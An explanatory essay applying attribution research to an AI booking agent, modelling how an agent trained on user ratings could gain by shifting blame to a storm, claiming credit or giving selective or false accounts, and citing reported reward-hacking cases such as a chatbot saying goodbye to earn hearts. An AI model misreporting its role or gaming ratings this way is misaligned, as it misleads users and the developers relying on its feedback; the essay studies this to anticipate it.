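# How AI agents can shape whom users credit and blame for outcomes

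## Credit, blame and the rating a user gives afterwards

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching, making bookings, writing code or sending messages. When a task ends well or badly, the user judges who or what caused the result, which psychologists call attribution. This judgment affects how much credit or blame the user gives the agent, and so any rating the user gives it afterwards. Developers can use these ratings to train later versions. In many products the agent also writes the message that tells the user what happened, so it can influence the judgment behind its own rating.

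Suppose a mother asks an agent to book flights for her family of four and insists on the cheapest fare. The agent books an itinerary with a 50-minute connection and does not mention another that costs £60 more but leaves three hours between flights. A storm delays the first flight by an hour, and the family misses the second and spends the night in an airport hotel. The next morning, the app asks the mother to rate the agent from one to five. A rating that a user gives after learning the outcome is called a retrospective rating.

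Her answer involves cause, responsibility, and blame or credit, which people don't separate in ordinary speech. A cause is anything that helped bring about the missed flight, including the weather. Responsibility is a matter of degree, and each share is a number between 0 and 1. She may assign half of the outcome to the agent, a fifth to herself and the rest to the storm. Blame is a bad judgment of someone for their part in a failure, and credit is a good judgment of someone for their part in a success. The storm was a cause, but it makes no sense to blame it. An agent without access to weather forecasts might have a large share of the responsibility but deserve little blame. If the weather had been clear, the same booking would have saved the family £60, and the mother might have given the agent credit for finding it.

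### How people look for causes

Bernard Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, traces the basic distinction of attribution theory to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who argued in 1958 that people explain the result of an action by factors within the person and factors within the environment. Later researchers call these internal and external causes. In the case of the missed flight, which causes are internal depends on whom the mother is judging. If she is judging the agent, its choice of itinerary and its silence about the £60 are internal causes, while her own instruction and the storm are external. If she is judging herself, her instruction is internal and the agent's choice is external. Self-serving bias is people's tendency to explain their own successes by internal causes and their failures by external ones.

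Harold Kelley proposed a test in 1967 for deciding on which side of Heider's distinction the cause of a particular event lies. People compare cases, much as an experimenter does, and look at what changes along with the outcome. They ask whether other agents given the same request also strand their customers (consensus), whether this agent strands customers only on this route or on all sorts of trips (distinctiveness), and whether its bookings on this route have gone wrong before (consistency). If other agents manage well while this one fails on many routes and has failed on this route repeatedly, the agent is the more likely cause. If every agent's customers repeatedly get stuck at this airport, and this agent does well elsewhere, the airport is the more likely cause. If the agent's bookings on the route have nearly always worked, the cause was probably something about that day, here the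 storm.

*The How and What of Why* (McArthur, 1972) tested Kelley's model. Sixty-four Yale undergraduates read short reports, for instance that John laughs at a comedian, each with one of the eight possible combinations of high and low consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. They then attributed the event to the person, the stimulus (the comedian), the circumstances or some mixture. With low consensus, low distinctiveness and high consistency, 86 percent of the answers named the person, against 24 percent in a control group of 23 students who had no such information. With all three high, 61 percent named the stimulus, against 18 percent in the control group. When consistency was low, students named the circumstances more often. These effects were in the directions Kelley's model predicted, but the students did not weigh the three kinds of information equally. Distinctiveness accounted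 for about 22 percent of the variance in answers naming the person, consistency for 16 percent and consensus for only 6 percent. Users may therefore give too little weight to how other agents would have handled a request, which is the consensus information they need when choosing between agents.

McArthur gave her students the information and pointed out that this left open whether people look for it unprompted. The mother has almost none of it, because she has seen only one booking and one storm. That puts her close to the control group, where nearly half of the answers named a mixture of causes. The agent may have access to records of thousands of bookings. If it told her that "most travellers make this connection", it would give her the comparison that leads people to attribute the outcome to the weather instead of the booking.

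Kelley was writing about judgments of people, but there is some evidence that people judge machines similarly. In an online experiment with 394 participants, Horstmann and Krämer (2022), in *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, told people either that the robot Pepper generated its quiz feedback itself or that programmers had fixed the feedback beforehand. Participants assigned more responsibility to the robot when they believed it was autonomous. But how sociable they found it depended directly only on whether the feedback was positive or negative. An unpleasant experience can apparently lower people's evaluation of a machine even when they have reason to attribute the experience to someone else.

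Whether a cause is internal is a poor predictor of whether the mother will use the agent again. Weiner called the internal-external distinction locus and added two more dimensions. Stability is whether the cause lasts. Controllability is whether someone could have changed it, and Weiner (2018) adds that one has to specify who, because a teacher can control their own unfairness but a student can't. Here are five possible explanations of the missed flight, classified as they would be if the mother were judging the agent.

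| Explanation | Locus | Stability | Who could control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent always sorts by price and ignores connection times | internal | stable | the developer, perhaps the agent |
| The agent skipped the forecast this once | internal | unstable | the agent |
| The mother insisted on the cheapest fare | external | depends on her habits | the mother |
| The airline sells connections too short for its usual delays | external | stable | the airline |
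| The storm | external | unstable | nobody |

People's expectations depend on how stable they think the cause of an outcome is. People who lose a coin toss hardly change their estimate of the next one, but people who fail at a task of skill lower theirs. Weiner argues that this is because skill lasts, not because it is internal. A mother who blames a storm for a missed flight can expect the next trip to go well, but she can't if she has traced the problem to how the agent sorts fares. Anger depends on whether the cause was controllable. An able person who fails for lack of effort makes others angry, while one who fails for lack of aptitude tends to get sympathy. "I did not check the forecast" and "I had no access to the forecast" both place the cause inside the agent, but they invite quite different reactions because only the first describes something the agent could have controlled.

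Weiner considers these links replicable, though his examples come mostly from classrooms and from attitudes to illness and stigma. *The consumer's reaction to delays in service* (2002), a study of airline delays in Spain, is closer to the family's case. It reports that passengers' attributions affected how angry they were, which in turn affected what they intended to do next. Its evidence is a statistical model of how the passengers' answers were correlated, which is weaker than an experiment that changed their attributions and measured whether their intentions changed as a result.

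Weiner argues that people search for causes mainly when an outcome is bad and unexpected, as when a car fails to start. A smooth trip doesn't prompt that search, so credit for it may still be unclaimed when the agent writes its closing message.

### Why the facts leave the shares open

The theories so far describe how people decide what caused an outcome. To determine what actually caused the missed flight, philosophers commonly start by asking whether the outcome would have differed had a given party acted otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the best-known version of this counterfactual test, which David Lewis published in 1973. Under his definition, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second.

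Had the mother not insisted on the cheapest fare, the agent would have booked the longer connection. Had the agent offered her the longer connection and had she taken it, the family would have caught the second flight. Without the storm, 50 minutes would have been enough. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, and "tight" for the agent's booking the short connection without offering the other,

missed = insisted × tight × storm

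Setting any one factor to 0 saves the trip, so the user, the agent and the storm all pass the test. Even here, the agent's part depends on a guess about what the mother would have said, which nobody can check. If she would have refused to pay £60 more, telling her would have changed nothing, and only a booking against her instruction would have helped.

The test gives only a yes or a no, but responsibility comes in degrees. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure that connects the two. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's conduct would have made the difference. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for her was decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter has responsibility 1. If she wins 11–0, five other supporters must switch before any one supporter's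 vote is decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6.

For the missed flight, N is 0 for the mother, the agent and the storm. Each scores 1, and the scores add up to 3. Shares that add up to 1 require another rule, which cannot be derived from the facts of the trip. The rule could be to give each an equal third, or to give more to whoever knew most about the risk.

Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge through blame, which they define roughly as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given its beliefs. Suppose the agent put the chance of a long delay at 10 percent. Its degree of blame is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If the mother put the chance at 1 percent, hers is 0.01. The definition doesn't apply to a storm, which has no beliefs. Someone could argue that the agent ought to have read a public forecast and should be judged by what it would have known, which would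 change its degree of blame.

People's judgments follow the responsibility measure to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on a game in which group members count triangles. The measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual model or a rule based on how far off each player's count was.

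The counterfactual test also has gaps. In a standard example, Suzy's stone shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have hit it. She broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw. The family's case would be similar if a strike grounded all later departures that day. They would have been stranded on either itinerary, and the agent could truthfully tell them that its choice had made no difference. Chance is also a problem, since three-hour connections sometimes fail. Lewis proposed asking whether the outcome would have been much less likely without the event, but people can disagree about what counts as much less likely.

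### True statements that mislead

When an outcome has several real causes, people single out some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers. The flowers would have lived if either had watered them, but many people count only the gardener's failure as a cause, because watering was his job. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) refines the formal definition of a cause to handle such judgments by taking account of what is normal or typical. Whether the agent's silence about the £60 is more like the gardener's failure or the Queen's depends on what one thinks a booking agent's job is.

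The cause a speaker selects also depends on the comparison they have in mind. *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (Hilton, 1991) builds this point into an account of explanation as part of a conversation. Suppose a storm delays a family's first plane and they miss their connecting flight. The short connection explains why they missed it when another family on the same delayed plane caught theirs, while the storm explains why they missed it when last week's passengers with the same booking got through. Both explanations are true, and an agent that writes the explanation chooses the comparison and therefore which cause to name.

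Stated responsibility is what a speaker says about who caused an outcome, whether or not it is accurate. It can mislead in two ways. A false account contains something untrue, such as "No flight with a longer connection was available" when the booking record shows that one was. A selective account leaves out something relevant, but every statement in it can be true: "A storm delayed your first flight, so you missed the second. I had booked the cheapest fare, as you asked." The mother will assume that a helpful speaker has mentioned whatever mattered, and will conclude that the agent had no better option worth mentioning. An agent can be equally selective to its own disadvantage, by apologising for its choice of connection and leaving out both the storm and her instruction.

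Every explanation leaves out most of the causes, so leaving something out isn't wrong in itself. A workable test is whether the missing fact would change the mother's mind. If she would assign the agent a tenth of the responsibility for the outcome after reading the message above, but half after learning about the £60, the message misled her, even if nobody can say what the correct share was.

### From a rating to a changed agent

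Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a widely used way of turning people's judgments into changes in a language model. The model writes answers, and people score them or pick the better of two. People are slow and training needs a great many judgments, so developers fit another model, the reward model, to predict what people would say. A common form sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

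P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that people should prefer A about 88 percent of the time. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that the kinds of answer that scored well become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The model need not want good ratings, or represent why one answer scored higher than another, for any of this to work. Whatever went along with high scores becomes more frequent.

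In RLHF, people usually rate an answer after reading it but before anyone acts on it, whereas the mother gives her star rating after the night in the hotel. To train on ratings like hers, a developer can treat the whole episode, from the first search to the closing message, as the output and the rating as its reward. Hindsight feedback, in which evaluators see real or simulated consequences before they judge, is a related method. Ratings can also change an agent without RLHF, as when a company runs two versions side by side and keeps the one with the higher average rating.

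In either case, a single rating covers both the booking and the explanation. Suppose two families have the same itinerary, storm and bad night. One receives a full account and gives two stars, while the other receives the selective account and gives four. The identical bookings can't explain the difference, so if the pattern repeats across many families, training on their ratings makes the agent more likely to send the selective message.

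## Why an agent rewarded on later ratings gains by moving blame

The two families rated the same booking differently because they had read different closing messages. A small model shows how much an agent trained on the ratings could gain from such a message. The model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured its numbers, which are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose users rate the agent from 1 to 5 by the rule

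rating = 3 + 2ya

where y is +1 if the task succeeded and −1 if it failed, and a is the share of responsibility that the user assigns to the agent. A user who thinks the agent had no part in the outcome gives it a 3 either way. A user who thinks it caused everything gives it a 5 after a success and a 1 after a failure.

Suppose the agent's true share is 0.5 and 60 percent of its tasks succeed. If users assign it that share, they rate it 4 after a success and 2 after a failure, so its mean rating is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. If its closing messages instead move the share to 0.7 after a success and 0.3 after a failure, the ratings become 4.4 and 2.4, and the mean rises to 3.6. With honest messages, the mean is 2 + 2p at a success rate of p, so the agent would have to halve its failures, from 40 to 20 percent of tasks, to reach 3.6.

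Which half of the rewording matters more depends on how good the agent is. Writing a₊ for the share users assign after a success and a₋ for the share after a failure, the mean rating is

3 + 2[p × a₊ − (1 − p) × a₋]

At 60 percent success, extra credit accounts for 0.24 of the 0.4 gain and reduced blame for 0.16. At 95 percent, extra credit accounts for almost all of it, 0.38, and reduced blame for 0.02. An agent gains mostly by shedding blame only if it fails more than half the time.

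An agent that sheds blame without taking more credit also gains less from doing better work. Each extra percentage point of success adds 0.02 × (a₊ + a₋) to the mean rating. If the agent's credit share stays at 0.5 while its blame share falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the sum drops from 1 to 0.8, and the same improvement raises the rating by a fifth less. If its credit share also rises to 0.7, the sum stays at 1 and the agent gains as much from improving as before.

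Some evidence suggests that the same failure hurts a party more when people trace it to that party. *The Impact of Service Operations Failures on Customer Satisfaction* compares American airline passengers whose flights were routine, delayed by weather or delayed by the airline. Satisfaction was lower after either kind of delay, and lowest when the airline was the cause. The delays were not randomly assigned, so the two kinds may have differed in other ways, such as length. An experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found a similar pattern in payments to people who could delegate a task. After a bad outcome, they earned more if a machine had failed on their behalf than if they had failed themselves. Delegating to another person did not raise their payments in this way.

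### The cost of each account of a failure

So far the message has affected only the user's attribution. But people also react to being accused, or to hearing an apology. Adding a term s for that reaction gives

rating = 3 + 2ya + s

After the missed flight, the agent could say nothing about the cause, blame the storm, blame the mother's insistence on the cheapest fare, or say that it should have offered her the longer connection. The table lists an invented effect of each response on the share and on the user's mood.

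| Account of the failure | Share assigned to the agent | Effect on mood (s) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Blames circumstances | 0.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Blames the user | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Blames itself | 0.7 | +0.6 | 2.2 |

Blaming the user earns a lower rating than silence here, and would earn a higher one only if the annoyance lowered the rating by less than 0.4. Even a mother who fully accepted the accusation, putting the agent's share at 0, would give 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, which only equals the rating for blaming the storm.

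Self-blame beats silence once the goodwill it earns exceeds 0.4. It does as well as blaming circumstances when the goodwill is 0.8, since 3 − 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.4. Between those two values, the agent does best to mention an outside cause, such as a storm, if there was a plausible one, and otherwise to apologise.

Weiner gives reasons to expect the costs to have these signs. He cites Averill's survey, which asked people to describe an occasion that had made them angry. Over 85 percent described either an act they considered voluntary and unjustified or an avoidable accident. A user who thinks the agent was at fault could well see its accusation as another unjustified act. Weiner also notes that people who miss a social engagement tend to give causes they could not control, such as a flat tyre, rather than admit they decided to stay in and watch television. Children as young as five understand and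 use this strategy.

The size of the goodwill is harder to defend, and it may depend on the share. In the airline study, passengers' dealings with staff affected their overall satisfaction less when the airline had caused the delay. If users treat agents similarly, an apology that convinces the mother the agent was at fault could also make her care less about how graciously it apologised. Simply adding s to the rating would then overstate the value of self-blame.

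### Two questions a rating form might ask

The rule applies when users rate how well the agent did. On many forms, they instead rate something closer to how satisfied they are. Weiner's account of emotion suggests that these answers depend on attribution in different ways. People are happy about a success whatever caused it, but they feel pride only if they think they caused it. In an example he borrows from Kant, everyone at a meal can enjoy the food, but only the cook can be proud of it.

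In the model, suppose the user and the agent split all the credit for a success, and the user's satisfaction is 4 + u, where u is the user's share. Say the cheap booking went well and saved the family £60. The agent could write that it had searched hundreds of fares to find this one, or that the mother's decision to insist on the cheapest fare had paid off.

| Message after a success | Agent's share | User's share | "How well did the agent do?" | "How satisfied are you?" |
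|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the credit | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Credits the user | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

The agent does better on the first question by claiming credit and on the second by giving it away. A developer who changed only the form's wording could therefore end up training the opposite habit. After a failure, the agent does better on both questions by blaming something external, such as a storm, because blaming the user hurts her self-esteem and blaming the agent invites anger.

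A common compromise, "How satisfied are you with the agent?", probably works more like the first question. Bendapudi and Leone (2003), in *Psychological Implications of Customer Participation in Co-Production*, had 124 American undergraduates read about six purchases by a student called Pat. In one, Pat chose a hotel room with a travel agent, and then either Pat or the agent phoned to reserve it. The view turned out better than expected, worse or about the same, regardless of who had called. For all six purchases, when the outcome was better than expected, students thought Pat would be less satisfied with the firm if Pat had done some of the work. When the outcome was worse than expected, Pat's part in the work made no significant difference.

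Bendapudi and Leone conclude that customers who take part claim some of the credit but refuse the blame. They measured satisfaction, not shares of responsibility, so they inferred how customers assigned credit and blame. That inference is open to dispute because *A light in the dark* (2017) reports two later experiments in which taking part reduced customers' self-serving bias. If the inference is right, an agent that credits the user risks a lower rating on any question about the agent itself. But credit may not be a fixed quantity. *Hiding Behind Machines* found that people who delegated a task that turned out well got as much recognition as if they had done it themselves, so an agent might be able to praise the mother's choice without losing anything.

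### Selection without intent

The agent writes its closing message after the trip is over. The message can't get the family onto the second flight, so it can affect the rating only through the user's beliefs and mood.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a formal way to identify such cases, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path leads from the agent's decision, through some variable, to its reward, the agent may have an "instrumental control incentive" on that variable, meaning that it can gain reward by influencing it. The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts can change users' opinions, which affect what they click on. Here, the path runs from the closing message, through whom the user credits or blames, to the rating. The paper's remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the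 user's original preferences. A comparable remedy here would be to score the agent on a rating predicted from the booking and its outcome, with the closing message withheld.

An incentive in this sense is a property of the set-up, not an intention of the agent. Suppose that an agent blames the storm after 10 percent of failures and says nothing about the cause after the other 90 percent. Training with the usual penalty for straying from the original model has a known best solution, which multiplies the starting odds between two messages by

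e^(d/β)

where d is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. The storm message leads by 0.4. With β at 0.2, its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the agent sends it after 45 percent of failures. With β at 0.1, the figure is 86 percent. All this requires is that the agent sometimes blames the storm to begin with, which is likely for a model that learned from human writing, where excuses are common.

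*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly harmless example from Meta's chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart. Users tended to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The researchers then compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. "Bye" appeared in 0.72 percent of replies with no weight on hearts, 2.0 percent with a moderate weight and 2.8 percent with the largest. The last version got 28 percent more hearts than the first, but it sometimes said goodbye to users who were still talking. The reward model also seemed poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. If a reward model for closing messages had the same weakness,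 it could score false excuses as highly as true ones.

Training can also change who makes a decision, which shifts responsibility before there is any outcome to explain. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, trains its coding model Composer on the responses of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function could not penalise it for code it had not written. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function. Training could similarly lead a booking agent to ask the mother to pick a connection without telling her which one was risky. In Bendapudi and Leone's second study, with 135 students, the firm gave Pat a choice about whether to take part. In four of the six purchases, students expected Pat to be more satisfied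 with the firm after a bad outcome if Pat had chosen to take part.

None of these examples involves a false account of who caused a failure. However, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that deception can be an unintended consequence of planning towards a goal. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which models became more deceptive when developers optimised them against human feedback.

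### What the model predicts

If the model is roughly right, training on retrospective ratings should have these effects:

1. After a success, the agent claims more of the credit if the form asks about the agent. If the form asks about the user's own satisfaction, it gives more of the credit to the user.
2. After a failure, it blames circumstances before it blames the user.
3. It accepts blame where the goodwill outweighs the larger share, and most often where there is no plausible outside cause.

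Responsibility exchange theory, which treats thanks, apologies, boasts and accusations as trades between seeming competent and seeming warm, suggests a similar balance for people.

To test these predictions, researchers need cases in which they know what happened, so that they can compare the record with how much responsibility the agent says it had. Self-serving messages alone are not enough, because a storm often is the main cause and an agent that blames it may be right. Researchers also need to compare the same agent before and after training on ratings, since an agent that already makes excuses before training may be imitating people.

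### Where the model could be wrong

The rule gives a 3 to any agent that users think played no part, however badly things went. Real evaluators are less fair. Passengers delayed by weather were still less satisfied than passengers on routine flights, and companies sometimes reward executives for gains that came from outside events, which economists call pay for luck. Suppose that half of the rating's movement depends on the outcome alone:

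rating = 3 + y(1 + a)

The same rewording then raises the mean rating from 3.3 to 3.5. An agent could get the same increase honestly by raising its success rate from 60 to about 67 percent, whereas under the original rule it would have to reach 80 percent. An agent gains less from how it explains an outcome as users base their ratings more on the outcome itself.

The true share of 0.5 is also an assumption. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares formal rules for dividing blame in simulated tasks. In a case where two agents had to coordinate, two of the rules blamed no one. A rule based on the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order they could have joined in, always assigned all the blame. Researchers can measure how far a message moves the shares users assign without choosing a rule, but they need one to say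 how far it moves those shares from the truth.

Users don't necessarily start from the true share, either. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people divided credit and blame with a partner after each round of a risky game, and the share they gave themselves was 0.081 higher on average after successes than after failures. If users did the same with an agent, and the gap was centered on 0.5, the agent's share would be about 0.46 after a success and 0.54 after a failure. Its mean rating would be 3.12 instead of 3.2. An agent that claimed slightly more credit than users gave it would then be correcting their mistake.

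An experiment that asked users only for shares would also miss the difference between responsibility and blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on older theories of blame, in which mitigating information can reduce blame even when responsibility remains.

The model also leaves out what users expected. Walton College's *Soaring Expectations* describes an analysis of airline passengers' reviews in which being bumped from a flight hurt satisfaction ratings more when advertising had raised expectations. Raised expectations did not worsen the effect of late arrivals or mishandled baggage, possibly because passengers don't always blame the airline for those. If so, an agent that boasts after every success will get a lower rating for its next failure than it otherwise would, at least when users trace the failure to the agent.

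Users may be sceptical of an explanation from a party that benefits from it. If they move the agent's share only halfway from 0.5 towards the share a message implies, the mean rating falls from 3.6 to 3.4. If they take an excuse as a sign of guilt and raise the agent's share to 0.6, the rating after a failure is 1.8, below the 2.0 for silence. The same suspicion would hurt an agent that truthfully said it had played only a small part.

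Users who deal with an agent repeatedly can also find out that an account was false. Suppose a user who finds out gives the agent a 1. If the chance of discovery is q, the expected rating for falsely blaming circumstances is 2.4 − 1.4q, which is higher than the rating for silence as long as q is below about 29 percent. If the user finds out after submitting her rating, the rating for that task is unaffected, though she may give lower ratings later.

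In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how ratings change when people learn the outcome. They had 200 people shop with a chatbot, rate its service from 1 to 5, and rate it again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback often made products sound better than they were, and its rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. The rating of one trained on hindsight feedback barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. Overselling therefore lowers ratings once people see the result, although the fall also reflects disappointment with the purchase itself.

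But an outcome exposes false promises much more reliably than false explanations. A buyer who was told that a television had 8K resolution can check the television. The mother who spends a night in an airport hotel learns that the connection failed, but not that a safer one cost £60 more. To find that out, she would have to look up the old fares or see the booking record. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are "less forgiving" than simulated tests, so each attempt to exploit the reward in effect becomes a bug report. That works when users can see that something is wrong, but a mother who blames the storm doesn't know there is anything to report.

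## How people divide credit and blame when nobody tells them

By the time the agent's closing message arrives, the mother has spent a night in an airport hotel and probably has her own idea of whose fault it was. An accurate account would raise the rating she gives the agent if she blames it for more than its real part, and lower the rating if she has already excused it. How much an agent gains by shifting blame therefore depends on how users divide credit and blame unprompted.

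### Credit for success, excuses for failure

In 1975 the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross reviewed the published experiments on self-serving bias. They found some evidence that people tend to take credit for their successes, but very little that people protect themselves by denying responsibility for their failures.

They also doubted that vanity explained the half that the evidence supported. A person with no pride at stake could still end up with lopsided explanations. People mostly try to succeed and expect to, so it makes sense for them to connect a success with what they did. When they fail, they look for something that got in the way. Someone who is improving at a task also sees effort and results rise together, while someone who fails every time sees no such connection.

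A reminder from an agent may be enough if the mother overlooks her own instruction because she never thought of it as a possible cause of trouble, but it may only annoy her if she overlooks the instruction because the thought is unpleasant.

In the experiments closest to a user working with an agent, two people do a task together. The experimenter then tells them that they succeeded or failed, regardless of how they did, and asks each privately who was responsible. Bendapudi and Leone review several of these experiments. In William Johnston's, from 1967, people turned a knob to hold a moving cursor at zero, believing that a partner in another room was helping, and showed no bias. Wolosin, Sherman and Till suspected that the task had been too strange, so in 1973 they had pairs make decisions together. People then claimed more responsibility after a success and assigned more to their partner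 after a failure.

Later experiments varied how close the partners were. Campbell and colleagues had pairs think up as many uses as they could for everyday objects such as a brick. Strangers took the credit for success and blamed their partner for failure, while friends accepted responsibility for both. This difference is hard to explain with a theory based only on expectations, because friends and strangers had the same task and the same invented results. Friends may also expect more of each other, so the finding doesn't rule out such a theory, but it suggests that the bias depends partly on how people feel about the person they would otherwise blame.

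*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) drew on far more evidence than Miller and Ross could. It combined 266 studies of whether people give more internal, lasting and wide-ranging causes for good events than for bad ones. They did, by an average of 0.96 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of 0.89 to 1.02 according to Coalson's thesis reviewing this work. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen explanation of a good event would score higher on these measures than one of a bad event about three times in four.

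The gap varies a good deal around this average. Mezulis and colleagues found that it was 1.05 in American samples, 0.70 in other Western ones and 0.30 in Asian ones. It was largest among children and older adults, and only 0.21 among people with depression. A company that trains one agent on ratings from all over the world is therefore probably averaging over users who already divide credit and blame quite differently.

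These figures don't measure how people divide responsibility for a joint result. A person can attribute her successes to talent and her failures to bad luck without claiming any particular share. Research on athletes suggests that the bias is weaker when people are asked about their share. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations when athletes explain their own wins and losses, but about 0.3 when they say how far they were personally responsible for their team's result. The second figure comes from only four studies, but it is the closer comparison for a user who has to divide credit or blame with an agent.

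### What became of the actor-observer asymmetry

A related claim, the actor-observer asymmetry, would have made prediction easier. In the early 1970s Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own conduct by the situation and other people's conduct by their character. If so, the mother who missed the flight would attribute her insistence on the cheapest fare to the family budget, and the agent's choice of connection to the kind of agent it is, whether the trip went well or badly.

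Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 published studies found almost no actor-observer asymmetry on average, although textbooks had presented it as firmly established for about three decades. The average effect was between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how the explanations were scored, and it was zero after correcting for journals' likely preference for positive results.

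The claim lasted so long partly because reviews kept citing a handful of early experiments that supported it, while the many studies that found no asymmetry, or the reverse, received little notice for decades. The asymmetry also does appear under some conditions, which helped the claim survive. For example, Malle found it when people explained hypothetical events and when the actor and the observer knew each other well.

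The most useful of these conditions is whether the event was good or bad. For bad events, the predicted asymmetry held, and people blamed their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. It reversed for good events, where people credited their own successes to themselves and other people's to the situation, so the two effects cancel when averaged. This pattern is close to self-serving bias, extended to how people explain what others do. The mother may therefore explain the agent's conduct by its character when it has let her down, though she has no general habit of doing so.

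### Joint work and known outcomes

People can also misjudge their share of joint work without favouring themselves. In 1979, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly separately asked the husband and wife in 37 married couples how much of the responsibility was theirs for each of 20 activities, ranging from making breakfast to causing arguments. For 16 of the 20, the couples' claimed shares added up to more than 100%. This egocentric bias appeared for causing arguments as well as for making breakfast, which we would not expect if people were only trying to look good.

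Ross and Sicoly's main explanation was memory. When the spouses gave examples of what each had contributed, they came up with more for themselves than for their partner. Those with the most lopsided lists tended to overclaim the most. The imbalance is more extreme when a user works with an agent. The mother remembers comparing dates and typing her request, but the agent may have checked several hundred fares in a few seconds without showing her any of them.

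How hard a user thinks the agent tried may also affect how she divides credit and blame. In experiments, people assigned credit or blame to pairs of contestants who tried to lift a box together, knowing how strong each one was and what fraction of that strength each had used. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues compare these judgments with several formulas in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*. The formula that matched best averages a contestant's effort with the chance that more or less effort, from either contestant, would have changed the result. Its predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes.

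Suppose two contestants can each exert a force of 5, and lifting the box takes a total of 5. The first uses 20 percent of his strength and the second uses 60 percent of hers, so their forces are 1 and 3 and the box stays on the ground. With her effort unchanged, he needed to use at least 40 percent for the box to rise. If every level of effort above the one he chose is equally likely, he would have reached that about three times in four. By the same reasoning, she needed at least 80 percent and would have reached it about half the time. The formula gives him more of the blame because he tried less and his trying harder was more likely to have raised the box.

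When two contestants exerted equal force, people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder, and more blame to the stronger one, who had held back. If users judge agents the same way, a very capable agent that works without visible strain would get less credit for a success and more blame for a failure. However, nobody in these experiments was judging a machine, and it isn't clear what users would count as effort in one.

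Outcome bias affects what people think of the decision itself, whereas the biases above concern who caused the outcome. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. With the operation, the man can expect to live to 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8, so it looks like a good choice.

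Baron and Hershey found that undergraduates rated a physician's decision more highly if the patient lived than if he died, although the odds were the same and the students knew everything the physician had known. In other cases, students were also more willing to let the decision-maker decide on their behalf if the outcome was good. That question is close to asking whether they would use an agent again. Most of the students who were asked agreed that outcomes should not count.

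This is a reason to expect users' ratings to change with the outcome even when their view of who caused it does not. The agent could also mention how the rejected option would have turned out. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with gambles, students thought better of a choice if the option the gambler had turned down would have gone badly. If the mother hears that passengers on the longer connection were also stranded, she may think better of the booking, even though the agent could not have known that when it booked.

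### Customers who do part of the work

These experiments mostly measured explanations or judgments of other people, not the ratings customers give a company. Bendapudi and Leone connected the two in their study of Pat's purchases. Besides the hotel room, Pat bought a bookshelf, a poster frame, custom-fit jeans, a lawyer's letter and a weight-loss plan. Each student read one of six versions of every purchase and rated from 1 to 9 how satisfied Pat would be with the firm.

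The researchers kept Pat's work separate from the result. The assembly went fine no matter who put the bookshelf together, and the shelf turned out sturdier or less sturdy than Pat had expected. Pat therefore had no good reason to claim credit or accept blame for its sturdiness. In a pretest, students rated Pat's effort 5.67 out of 7 when Pat took part and 2.42 when Pat didn't, so they had noticed the difference in labour.

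A customer who helps produce a result and shares responsibility evenly should give the firm less credit if the result is good and less blame if it is bad. Taking part should then lower her satisfaction after good results and raise it after bad ones. Bendapudi and Leone found only the first effect, so they concluded that customers claim credit but refuse blame.

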